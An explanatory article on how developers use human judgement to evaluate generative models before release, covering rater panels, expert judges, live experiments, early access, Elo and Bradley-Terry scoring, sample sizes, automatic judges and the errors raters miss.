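# Human evaluation of generative models before release: rater panels, expert judges, live experiments and early access

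## Why do developers ask people to judge a model, and in what ways?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, video or sound after training on a very large number of existing examples. A user types a request, called the prompt, and the model returns an output, such as a cover letter or a portrait. The companies that build these models replace them often, sometimes every few months, and each time they have to decide whether the new version, called the release candidate, is better than the one people already use.

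A machine can check whether some outputs are correct. A sum has one right answer, and programmers check code with unit tests, which run one piece of the code and compare the result with the expected one. A few properties of pictures can be checked this way too. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024), in *Finding the Subjective Truth*, mention the number of objects in an image. If the prompt specified five apples and the picture shows four, the model got it wrong. But nobody can write an answer key for a portrait. Two letters of condolence can both be free of errors while one of them is cold, and a page layout can contain everything the client asked for and still be unpleasant to read. Hansa Srinivasan, an engineering lead on Google's image model Nano Banana, made the same distinction in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *How Google’s Nano Banana Achieved Breakthrough Character Consistency*.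 Srinivasan said that an evaluator can check the answer in mathematics, whereas faces and aesthetic quality are "very hard to quantify".

The same difficulty affects the release decision. In the talk *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, Microsoft engineer Burns (2025) observed that a new model rarely gives a clear signal of "working" or "broken", because any change may improve some responses and worsen others. Somebody has to judge whether the gains were worth the losses. Developers give part of this job to automatic judges, models that imitate human ratings, because people are slow and cost money. Even so, *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) describes human evaluation as still the gold standard, though it acknowledges that the pace of new models makes human studies hard to carry out.

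### Rater panels

A rater panel is a group of people, usually paid, who judge outputs under fixed instructions. Most often they make pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. The instructions can be very short. In *V8 Rating Party!*, Midjourney asked volunteers among the users of its image generator to choose the more beautiful of two images, or to press "skip" if they were unsure. Such votes can be used to train a model as well as to evaluate it, and Midjourney wanted these mainly to train the unfinished model. In *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)*, it spent one more day collecting votes on images that contain text, to see if it could improve the lettering before release.

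Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, who work for the annotation company Rapidata, show how large and how fast a panel can be. They used mobile apps to collect over 2 million votes from 144,292 people in 145 countries, comparing four image models. Each person answered one of three questions: which image they preferred, which looked more plausible and had fewer odd or impossible things in it, or which better matched the caption. People judging preference or plausibility never saw the prompt. They took 12.5 seconds on average to complete a session of up to three comparisons, so each comparison probably took around four or five seconds. To keep people attentive, the company mixed in check tasks with an obvious answer and made anyone who clicked too quickly wait five seconds.

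The simplest measure from such a panel is the win rate, the share of its comparisons that a model wins. If raters pick the new model in 60 pairs out of 100, its win rate is 60%, and 50% would mean they favour neither model overall. When they compare many models, developers usually turn the votes into a strength score on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), a type of fact sheet that developers publish with a model, gives a separate score for each type of task. For legible text inside images, the new model scored 1198, give or take 18, and Google's earlier Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 997, give or take 10.

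The alternative is single-output rating, in which a person sees one output and gives it a mark or answers a question about it. The 249 paid annotators in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) answered two yes/no questions about each image: whether it matched the prompt and whether it was of good quality. The quality question was partly meant to make annotators less likely to mark an image as a mismatch because it was ugly. Three people judged each image, and the majority decided whether it matched.

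A known weakness of marks is that people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of marks at the ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. The annotators' rankings were more alike when they compared pairs.

But a comparison doesn't show whether the winner is any good. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, voters can also choose "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that never changed, and 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad". If the site had forced a choice, each of those votes would have produced a winner that the voter considered unacceptable. The share also rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the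 same pairs of models, while in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Judgments that a model is good enough therefore seem to become outdated in a way that judgments of which model is better do not, and a developer who compares this year's acceptance rates with last year's may be measuring a change in the raters' standards rather than in the model.

### Expert judges and hands-on testing

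An expert judge works professionally in the field being judged. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) recruited ten professional graphic designers, in two groups of five, to compare posters, logos, flyers and similar designs from four image models. The pay averaged about $90 an hour for 13 to 16 hours of work over a week. The organisers advised spending about two minutes on each evaluation. Going by the total hours, that must mean two minutes for a whole set of four images, which a designer judged in six pairs, so even these experts spent less than half a minute on each pair.

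Other expert judging is far slower. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of professional tasks in 44 occupations, had people from each occupation compare finished work such as spreadsheets and slide decks. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts wrote down their reasons. OpenAI used human judges because the work was too complex to grade automatically with confidence. Its experimental automatic judge agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

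Both studies used blinding, hiding which model made each output so that a famous name could not sway the judges. Zhu and colleagues gave the four image models code names. Judges can sometimes still recognize a model by its output. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style alone, and they concede that an expert might still have guessed the model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok, xAI's model, occasionally referred to itself by name.

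How far should anyone trust a handful of experts? One check is inter-rater agreement, the degree to which different people give the same judgement, corrected for chance. Suppose two raters look at 100 pairs of images and agree on 70. That sounds respectable, but two people tossing coins would agree on about 50. The raters have covered 20 of the 50 points between coin-tossing and perfect agreement, which gives a score of 0.4. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure, works on this principle, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For the designers' rankings of overall preference in *TASTE* it came to about 0.19. That is low, although statistical tests showed the rankings were not random, and some of the gap may simply be a difference in taste. (The 71% in *GDPval* is a raw figure, without the correction, so the two numbers do not compare.)

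Experienced people also test models without a script, which is called hands-on testing or, informally, a "vibe check". It is part of the release process OpenAI described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The testing has no fixed length and produces an impression, perhaps a page of notes. Users also test models this way for themselves. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical. They found that 82% had tested models this way, most commonly on tasks from their own work, and 86% had met a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores (its results on standard test sets) would suggest. The sample was small and came from social media, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight.

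### Live experiments

In a live experiment, or A/B test, the developer gives the new model to randomly chosen users, keeps the rest on the old one, and compares what the two groups do. Unlike rater panels and experts, who know that they are judging, many of these users never learn that they took part. In the experiment in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), the Chinese social platform RedNote sent 10% of its live traffic to each group and recorded, among other things, how often people skipped the model's answer or searched again. *Our Setup for A/B Testing LLMs with Millions of Users* describes similar tests at Photoroom, a photo-editing company, which measures how many users export a finished picture and how long they take to do so.

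Live experiments measure differences in behaviour, which the developer then has to interpret. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven-day tests at Meta of chat models that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight models increased what the company calls engagement, by up to 19.4% on its measure of depth. These results show how much people used the characters, but don't directly measure how good the replies were.

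Developers can also ask users to vote inside the product. For two weeks in November 2025, xAI showed live users blind pairs of answers from its old and new models. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), users preferred the new model 64.78% of the time.

### Early access

In early access, selected outsiders use an unreleased model on tasks they choose themselves. The model has to fit into a workflow, the steps a person or firm follows to get a piece of work done. For example, a shop owner might photograph a shoe, have the model replace the background, add the price and upload the file, in which case the model does one of the four steps.

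Anthropic gives a small group of customers a new model days before everyone else. According to Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026), these customers, including the legal software firm Harvey and the app-building service bolt.new, try the model on real workloads to find out where it breaks and whether they can offer it to their own users on launch day. Staff at bolt.new kept their first impressions to themselves for a while to avoid biasing one another. In a looser arrangement described in *V8.1 Alpha*, Midjourney asked users who had tested version 8.0 for a month to report anything it did better than the new version 8.1.

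Early access produces bug reports, the testers' own benchmark results and many opinions, which can conflict. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) quoted one early tester who called the OpenAI model world leading at operating a computer, and another who thought Anthropic's Fable was "quite a bit better" on almost every task. Both may have been right about their own work. OpenAI had a narrower aim for its limited preview of GPT-5.6, which was to learn whether legitimate users could still complete normal work with the new safeguards switched on.

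### The four signals side by side

Developers usually gather these signals in roughly this order, from cheap judgements by strangers to use by people who depend on the result, but the order varies from one developer to another. xAI ran its live test before announcing the model, and Midjourney let volunteers work with V8 while it was still changing from month to month.

| Signal | Who judges | Typical group size | Time per judgement | What comes out | What the judge has at stake |
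|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater panel | Members of the public, usually paid | Dozens to over 100,000 | Seconds | Win rates, strength scores, average marks | Small pay, penalties for careless answers |
| Expert judges and hands-on testing | Professionals in the trade, experienced staff | A handful to dozens | Two minutes for a set of images, over an hour for complex work; open-ended if hands-on | Rankings with reasons, written impressions | A fee or salary, professional standing |
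| Live experiment | Ordinary users, often unaware of the test | A share of all users, such as 10% per group | No separate judgement; one or two weeks of use | Changes in behaviour, sometimes votes | The task they came to do |
| Early access | Chosen customers or volunteers | A few firms, or a community that opts in | Days to a month | Bug reports, testers' own scores, opinions | Their own work and customers |

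Anyone who has to act on these signals needs to know which faults each one can reveal and why a model that people prefer can still fail in their work.

The model that raters prefer for one task may not be the one they prefer for another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) reports that raters preferred that model to the earlier Gemini 3 Pro Image for pictures made from scratch, with scores of 1073 and 1021. For changing objects and surroundings in an existing picture, they preferred the earlier model, with scores of 1042 and 1018. The margins of error do not overlap in either case. Someone who edits photographs all day would have been worse off switching to the newer model. Raters also cannot see some faults. Nicole Brichtova, the product lead for Nano Banana, told Sequoia Capital that advertisers had been asking for years for pictures that show their product exactly as it is,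 because they cannot use them otherwise. A rater who compares two attractive pictures of a shoe for a few seconds, without ever having seen the shoe, cannot tell which one the shop would have to reject.

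## How does a rater panel turn votes into a score?

Google DeepMind reports a score of 1198 points for Gemini 3 Pro Image on legible text inside images, and 1150, give or take 14, for the runner-up, OpenAI's GPT-Image 1. Both scores come from people comparing pictures, so how much a 48-point lead means depends on how many votes the developer collected and how it collected them. Google DeepMind publishes scores for 16 tasks and outlines the prompts, but it doesn't give the number of raters or votes, the wording of the question or how it recruited people. The two-million-vote study by Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen is a better guide to those steps, though it was also an advertisement for their employer's service.

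### Collecting the votes

The developer first chooses the prompts, which determine what the score measures. Google DeepMind used one group of prompts to measure particular abilities, such as editing a chart or following a doodle, and another drawn from popular uses of its earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, to check that the new model did not do noticeably worse on them. Prompts from real use are closer to what customers will do, but they underrepresent tasks a model does badly, because people stop asking for them. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen took 282 prompts from published test sets. Some are ordinary ("average man mugshot photo") and others are deliberately difficult, such as "Tcennis rpacket", which tests whether a model can interpret misspellings.

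The models then produce their outputs. Because a single image may be unusually good by chance, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen had each of their four models make four images per prompt. They paired every image with the 12 from the other models, which gave 96 different pairs per prompt. Within a few days, they collected 26 votes on each pair for each of their three questions, for a total of more than two million votes across 282 prompts. Scores also depend on the models' settings. Google DeepMind tested its new model with web search on, so someone who uses it without search may get weaker results than the raters saw.

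The raters should resemble the people who will use the model, or at least differ from them only in ways that don't affect their votes. Rapidata translates everything into the language of each rater's phone. Compared with the world's population, its panel tended to be younger, with too many people from Africa and somewhat too few from Asia and North America. But a panel that matched the world's population perfectly would still be wrong for a product sold mainly to American design studios.

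The developer has to hide which model made which picture and shuffle which side each model's picture appears on. Suppose one rater in ten always taps the left picture and the others are evenly divided. A model that always appeared on the left would win 55% of the votes without being any better. If the software puts each model on the left half the time, these taps favor neither model. They still pull the result slightly toward 50%, so a real win rate of 57% would come out as about 56%.

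The score also depends on the question raters are asked. Rapidata used the same images from four models to ask people which image they preferred and which was more plausible. DALL-E 3 came second and Stable Diffusion last on preference, and the two swapped places on plausibility. A developer who writes that "raters preferred" a model should therefore print the exact question.

Hidden check items keep raters attentive but reduce the share of answers that count toward the score. In Rapidata's sessions on how well an image matched its caption, one of the two tasks was a check, so half of the answers were used only for quality control. The checks also catch only raters who aren't looking at the images. A rater who gives the images to an AI model and copies its answer would probably pass the checks.

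### From votes to a strength score

The win rate is enough to summarize a comparison of two models, but it can mislead when there are five, because a model's win rate depends on which opponents it was compared with, as Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026) point out in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*. For example, a mediocre model will look strong if it was compared mostly with weak ones.

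The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that every model has a single strength, which is a positive number. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Nobody observes the strengths, so software estimates them from the votes. It can start with equal strengths, calculate how many wins they predict for each model, raise the strength of any model that won more often than predicted, lower the strength of any that won less often, and repeat until the strengths barely change. Votes between A and C, and between B and C, also help to place A relative to B.

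Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen scaled the models' strengths to add up to 100. On the preference question, Flux.1 had 29.86, DALL-E 3 had 24.17, Midjourney had 23.98 and Stable Diffusion had 21.99. By the formula, Flux.1 would beat Stable Diffusion in 58% of comparisons (29.86 / (29.86 + 21.99)). So even the highest- and lowest-scoring models were not very far apart, and Stable Diffusion would still win about four times in ten.

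When the gaps are this small, a modest error can change the ranking. After finishing the study, the two researchers found that 19 of Stable Diffusion's prompts had been corrupted and had produced bland or senseless images. They estimate that this affected about 1.5% of all comparisons and consider it negligible. But if all four images for each of those prompts were faulty, the share would be 3.4% of all comparisons and nearly 7% of Stable Diffusion's. If raters also rejected every faulty image, excluding those images would raise Stable Diffusion's win rate against DALL-E 3 from 48% to about 51%. Stable Diffusion's last place is therefore uncertain, though Flux.1's first place looks safe either way.

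On the Elo scale, a model's score is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, plus a constant that the developer can choose freely. For a gap of *d* points,

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In the text rendering example, *d* is 48, and 10^(−48/400) is about 0.76. Google's expected win rate is therefore 1/1.76, or about 57%, which means raters would pick its picture over OpenAI's about 57 times in 100 comparisons. This calculation assumes the chess formula, because Google DeepMind calls the numbers Elo scores but doesn't give the formula it used.

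The scores also have margins of error, 18 points for Google's model and 14 for OpenAI's. If these are 95% margins and the two errors are independent, the margin on the gap is √(18² + 14²), or about 23 points. The real gap could then be from 25 to 71 points, or a win rate of 54% to 60%.

Because the constant is arbitrary, only score differences within the same task are meaningful. Gemini 3 Pro Image's scores of 1268 for infographics and 1198 for text rendering therefore don't show that it is better at infographics. Ranking first also doesn't show that a model does a task well. Gemini 3 Pro Image leads the text rendering table, but Google DeepMind lists small text, which is often blurry, among its known limitations.

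Separate scores per task are still much more useful than one overall score. Against the earlier Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the gaps imply a win rate of 76% in text rendering and 53% in visual design. A panel would correctly report an overall win rate of about 65% if it mixed the two kinds of prompt equally, or 55% if it used nine design prompts for every text prompt, but neither figure would be much use to a poster designer.

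A single score per model may also be too simple. Raters might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, for instance if each model is strong on different prompts. The software will still produce scores, but they will depend on which pairs raters saw most often. This matters when a platform shows some pairs more than others, perhaps to rank closely matched models sooner. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing each vote by the probability that the platform would show that pair. Votes on rarely shown pairs then count for more, and the ranking no longer depends on how often the platform showed each pair.

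### How many votes are enough?

A fair coin lands heads 57 or more times in 100 tosses about one time in ten. So if 57 of 100 raters choose the new model, the developer can't rule out luck. The standard formula for the number of votes needed is

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

Here *p* is the real win rate. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the models are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For *p* = 0.57, the formula gives 398, or about 400 votes.

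The formula treats each vote as independent, as if it came from a different person. Real panels don't work like that. Somebody who likes saturated colours will keep choosing the model that produces them, so that person's fiftieth vote adds less than the first. Statisticians account for this with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of votes per rater and *r* measures how much more alike two votes by the same person are than two votes by different people. At *r* = 0 they are no more alike, and at *r* = 1 each rater always votes the same way, so that 50 votes count as one. With 50 votes per rater and *r* = 0.05, which sounds harmless, the design effect is 3.45. The 400 votes become about 1,400.

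The table applies the same arithmetic to four of Google's tasks, each time comparing Gemini 3 Pro Image with the runner-up.

| Task | Gap in Elo points | Expected win rate | Independent votes needed | Votes needed at 50 per rater, *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing several characters | 216 | 78% | about 20 | about 80 |
| Text rendering | 48 | 57% | about 400 | about 1,400 |
| Popular uses of the earlier model | 42 | 56% | about 540 | about 1,900 |
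| Visual design | 21 | 53% | about 2,200 | about 7,500 |

Detecting a lead half as large takes roughly four times as many votes. A small panel can detect a large improvement, but it will often miss a small one or an equally small loss. Google DeepMind's statement that its new model leads on every task is weakest for visual design, because the two models' margins of error overlap there.

A developer can reduce the design effect by asking more people for fewer votes. At five votes each it falls to 1.2, and 480 votes from 96 people give about as precise a score as 1,400 votes from 28. Here *m* counts only a rater's votes on the pair of models being compared, so a rater who spreads 50 votes evenly over ten pairs contributes five to each. But the developer has to recruit and instruct each new person. Among the data sets that Aczel and colleagues analysed, one panel of nearly 2,000 people averaged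 53 comparisons per person, while another had five raters who made over 3,000 each. The value of *r* varies too, and a developer has to estimate it from the panel's own votes.

Votes on the same prompt also resemble each other, and in very large panels this can matter more. Rapidata collected 416 preference votes per prompt for any two models, or about 117,000 over the 282 prompts. If *r* were 0.05 here too, the design effect would be nearly 22, and the votes would be equivalent to about 5,400 independent ones. Doubling the votes on each prompt would add only about 100 to this effective total, while spreading the existing votes over twice as many prompts would nearly double it, to around 10,300. A very large vote count, such as the advertised two million, can therefore suggest more precision than the panel provides, and the number of prompts deserves as much attention as the number of people.

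### Weighing raters by reliability

The plain Bradley-Terry model gives a careful rater and a bored one the same influence. Aczel and colleagues add a quality number *q* for each rater, between 0 and 1. With probability *q* the rater really looks and judges, and otherwise the rater tosses a coin:

P(the rater picks A) = *q* × *a* / (*a* + *b*) + (1 − *q*) × ½

If attentive people choose A 70% of the time, a rater with *q* = 0.6 will choose it 62% of the time.

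The software estimates how careful each rater is from the votes alone. It starts with a guess at the models' strengths and every rater's *q*, then calculates how likely each vote is to have been a real judgement rather than a coin toss. Suppose the stronger model in a pair should win 80% of the time, and the rater has *q* = 0.8. A vote for the stronger model counts as 0.86 of a vote, and one for the weaker model counts as 0.62, because it is more likely to have been a coin toss. The software then updates the strengths with these weights, raises the *q* of raters who tend to agree with the current ranking, and repeats.

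Aczel and colleagues asked 112 people to compare pictures from 28 image compression models. Each person saw an original and two compressed versions, and chose the version that looked more like the original. Fifty of the raters had passed tests of colour vision and of seeing faint grey shapes on a white or black background, and had done practice comparisons. To imitate repeating the study, the researchers randomly redrew the panel from its own members 10,000 times and counted how often each method identified the model that an official leaderboard ranked first.

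| Raters | Plain Bayesian Bradley-Terry | With rater quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50 screened | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 62 unscreened | 23.6% | 61.4% |
| All 112 | 75.3% | 99.3% |

Adding 62 unscreened raters to the 50 screened ones doubled the number of votes but gave worse results with the plain method, which ignores rater quality. When the method modeled rater quality, the extra votes did almost no harm. But screening mattered more than the choice of method. Modeling rater quality with unscreened raters gave much worse results than using the plain method with screened ones. The researchers say that modeling rater quality helps little when all the raters are good.

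There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The screened raters had also practised, so the tests alone may not explain the difference. The effect was concentrated at the very top of the ranking. For the full order of the 28 models, weighting the unscreened raters changed the agreement with the leaderboard only from 0.837 to 0.843, where 1 is a perfect match. Two of the three authors worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of evaluation, as they disclose.

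The task was also unusually favourable. Which picture looks more like the original is nearly a factual question, so a rater who keeps disagreeing with everyone else is probably careless. With posters or portraits, the same rater may simply have different taste, but the software cannot distinguish that from carelessness. It would lower that person's *q* and make the panel look more unanimous than it is.

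The method also needs a fair number of votes from each person to estimate their reliability, and with few votes per rater it did no better than the plain version. But the design effect is a reason to use many people with a handful of votes each. Rapidata's raters averaged about 15 votes each across the three questions, so a panel like that has to rely mostly on check items.

### Stretching human votes with an automatic judge

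If 1,400 votes for one pair of models on one task are too expensive, a developer can supplement human votes with ratings from an automatic judge, which are cheap but biased. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic remedy, which is to measure the judge's bias with a small amount of human data and correct for it. The general method is called prediction-powered inference.

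Suppose the judge compares the new model with the old one on 10,000 prompts and prefers the new one 62% of the time. On 400 other prompts that people have also voted on, the judge prefers the new model 64% of the time and people prefer it 57% of the time. The judge overrates the new model by 7 percentage points there, so the developer subtracts 7 from 62 and gets 55%.

The corrected score improves on the 57% from the human votes alone by removing some of the luck in the choice of the 400 prompts. The judge picked the new model more often on those prompts than on the 10,000, which suggests that the 400 happened to suit it. The correction works well only if the judge's verdicts closely track the human ones, and a judge that often disagrees with people adds noise.

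A realistic rate of agreement between the judge and human voters is 68.34%, which *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports for GPT-5.2 on votes from a public voting site. If wins are evenly split and there are no ties, subtracting the judge's whole error at that rate would make 400 human votes only as precise as about 320 votes without a judge, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

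The solution is to trust the judge only partly. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) write out the version with a weight λ, which amounts to

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all the other prompts − judge's average on the human-rated prompts)

At λ = 1 the estimate gets the full correction, 57 + (62 − 64) = 55%, and at λ = 0 it is the human average of 57%. When there are far more judged prompts than human-rated ones, the best λ is the covariance of the judge's and people's verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. Under the same assumptions, λ is about 0.37 for a judge that agrees with people 68% of the time, which makes the estimate 56.3%. This estimate is about as precise as an average of 460 human votes, compared with the 400 actually collected. Even a judge that agreed with people 85% of the time would raise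 that equivalent to only about 780 votes.

Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate at a task than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the judge rates. This is very often the situation with a release candidate, because the developer hopes it is better than any model available to judge it. In their experiments, savings above a factor of two were rare and occurred only when the best current models judged much weaker ones. The proof deals mainly with right-or-wrong scores, but a slightly weaker limit holds for judges that give graded scores.

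They also show why a developer shouldn't skip the human votes when the judge seems good. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time can still overrate one model by 15 percentage points and underrate another by 15. In the worst case, it could reverse the order of two models that are almost 30 points apart. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) similarly concludes that human labels are needed, because the judge's own comparisons can't show whether it favors a longer answer for its quality or for its length. In tests of 15 judges, the bias toward length was strong in cheap models and absent in the most advanced ones, so a developer has to check its own judge against some trusted human labels.

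The estimates can also fail for a much simpler reason if the judge's scores and the human votes are on different scales. In *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the average squared error of the estimated win rates was 0.0014 with 100 human votes alone and 0.495 after a full correction with a judge's raw scores, which correspond to errors of about 4 and 70 percentage points. Rescaling the scores to fit the human votes recovered much of the possible gain.

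A developer can also use the judge before collecting any votes, to choose which outputs people see. The developer sorts the outputs into ten groups by the judge's score and takes a proportional number from each, so that an unlucky draw can't fill the sample with easy wins. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on three sets of human preference votes. Without the groups, using the judge's scores to correct the estimate reduced the squared error by roughly 4% to 38%, depending on the data and the judge. Sorting into ten groups and taking a plain average of the human votes reduced it by about 7% to 38%. With the groups, even the best possible linear correction removed only another 1% to 3.5%, and the corrections that the researchers could actually fit from the votes increased the error very slightly. Both methods use the judge's scores, so a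 developer who has already used them to choose the sample gains little by also using them to correct the estimate.

Ten groups can also be too many. One data set had four kinds of task, so ten groups for each made 40. With a budget of 100 votes, most groups received only two, and five groups per task gave a smaller error. Liu and colleagues also found that a smaller error in each model's score did not always help to pick the best model, which is usually what a developer wants to know.

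For Bradley-Terry scores, Sargent and colleagues combine the correction with their weighting of rarely shown pairs. If the judge is useless, the method reduces the judge's weight towards zero and relies on the human votes. In simulations, the method cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 53%, partly by favouring cheaper comparisons. They also proved that the platform has to keep collecting some human votes on randomly chosen pairs as long as the judge is imperfect.

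### Separate scores from few votes

Google's 16 scores show which tasks a model does well, but each task needs its own votes. At 1,400 votes per task, comparing two models on all 16 tasks would take 22,400 votes. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) aims to produce similarly detailed scores from far fewer votes. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, but nothing in the Gemini model card suggests that Google used the method there.

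The researchers treat the ratings as a three-dimensional table, with a row for each model, a column for each prompt and a layer for each rater. Each cell holds that rater's view of how well the model does on the prompt. Automatic judges fill many cells in their own layers, but the human layer is nearly empty. The researchers assume that about ten underlying skills explain the whole table. For each skill, they multiply three numbers: how much of it the model has, how much the prompt requires and how much weight the rater gives it. Adding up the results gives the value of the cell. Statisticians call this tensor factorisation.

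The software fits the scores in two stages. It first estimates the skills of the models and the demands of the prompts from the automatic judges alone. It then holds those estimates fixed and uses the human votes only to estimate how much people care about each skill. This leaves so few numbers to estimate that a few votes can be enough. The second stage can also reverse a judge's preference if people consistently want the opposite, so the judges don't have to share people's taste.

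Maia Polo and colleagues tried this on one collection of image prompts and two of text prompts, using 8 to 24 automatic judges. For the images and one of the text collections, the judges were all the same small Gemini model, given different instructions. Some compared two outputs, and others wrote a checklist for the prompt and checked an output against it. The method predicted human votes better than approaches that used human votes alone. With only 10% of the votes, fewer than two per image prompt, it could distinguish between models on individual types of task. The data showed no clear difference between Google's older image model Imagen and its competitor SDXL on prompts that combined several elements, but Imagen did clearly worse on prompts that involved counting several kinds of object. These categories are narrow, with 10 and 11 prompts, so they may be weak evidence about counting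 in general.

The advantage shrinks when human votes are plentiful. On the image prompts, which had several votes each, a model fitted to human votes alone also did well once it had enough votes. Having many human votes can also make the margins of error too narrow, because they leave out errors from the first stage. In simulations of this case, margins meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 85% to 92% of the time. Refitting everything on simulated data corrected most of this shortfall and made the margins about 20% wider.

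Judges that are near-copies of one another are a bigger danger. If they also use the wrong criteria, the error can reach about twice the normal level. Adding more copies doesn't help, so the remedy is to add judges with different criteria. Maia Polo and colleagues advise using a program instead of judges where it can check the answer, as with code that has tests.

They also withheld all of a model's human votes and predicted how it would do with people. The predictions were close, and for images they mostly got right which of two models people would prefer. A developer with no time for a panel may want to use this method on a release candidate, but the withheld models came from the same pool as the models whose votes trained the software on what people care about. If a new model has a fault that none of the automatic judges checks for, its predicted score will not include it. Accounting for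 that fault requires votes from people who have seen the new model's own outputs.

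## What do ordinary raters notice, and what do they miss?

Ordinary raters are good at noticing faults that take no research or special knowledge, such as a hand with six fingers or a refusal to answer a harmless question. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured this for text in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They hired people through Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants, to check responses for ten kinds of error, while a separate group rated the same responses for overall quality. To test attention, they included a response to a completely different prompt in some pairs, and raters marked it lower over 97% of the time. Raters also agreed well on what counts as a refusal, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.94, compared with 0.64 for factual errors.

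Panels can also show clearly which model people prefer. For the HUMAINE study, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain chat with two anonymous models at once, on a topic of their choice. The median session took about 15 minutes. Participants called the two models equal overall in only 10% of comparisons, and the researchers estimated a 95.6% probability that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best liked of the 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, which has an interest in showing that panels like this are useful.

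### Style is easier to judge than substance

The same participants found it much harder to say which model had done the task better. On task performance and reasoning, people under 35 declared a tie in 32% of comparisons and people aged 55 or over in 39%, compared with 17% to 20% across all age groups on communication style. The models may really have been closer in substance than in style. Even so, people rarely declared an overall tie, so in at least a fifth of comparisons they must have rated the models equal on the task and picked an overall winner on other grounds.

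Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, gave 780 untrained people five short passages each and asked whether a person or a machine had written them. The passages were stories, news articles or recipes. People were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2. With its successor, GPT-3, they were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. They were about as confident with GPT-3 as with GPT-2, choosing "definitely" for around half of their answers.

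Clark and colleagues then read 150 of the explanations people gave for their answers about GPT-3. About 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or tone, and 25% concerned what the text meant. People also drew opposite conclusions from the same feature, with some taking a grammatical mistake as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine.

When trying to recognise machine text, people relied on grammar and style, which GPT-3 already handled well, and paid less attention to the content, where it made more of its mistakes. This is worrying, even though recognising machine text matters little to most developers. Models have become far more fluent since, so judging by fluency is now even less reliable.

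### A confident tone hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Paid raters looked for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The table shows the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Tone of the response | Paid raters | Researchers |
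|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

With no instruction, the raters reported about one error for every five that the researchers found. With an assertive tone, they reported one for every eleven. The researchers checked 300 responses across five styles, at most about 60 per style, so the rise in the error rate they found, from 20.3% to 24.6%, could easily be chance. The gap between their error rates and the raters' is much too large to be chance, although the researchers admit that they weren't entirely neutral judges.

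One explanation is that people form a general impression first and then judge the details to match. In support of this, raters marked the responses to the wrong prompt as less factual, even though an irrelevant response can still be true. Assertive responses also got higher marks for overall quality (correlation 0.68), while factual errors lowered those marks only a little. If two models differ mainly in how sure they sound, a panel may well prefer the more confident one, whether or not it is right more often.

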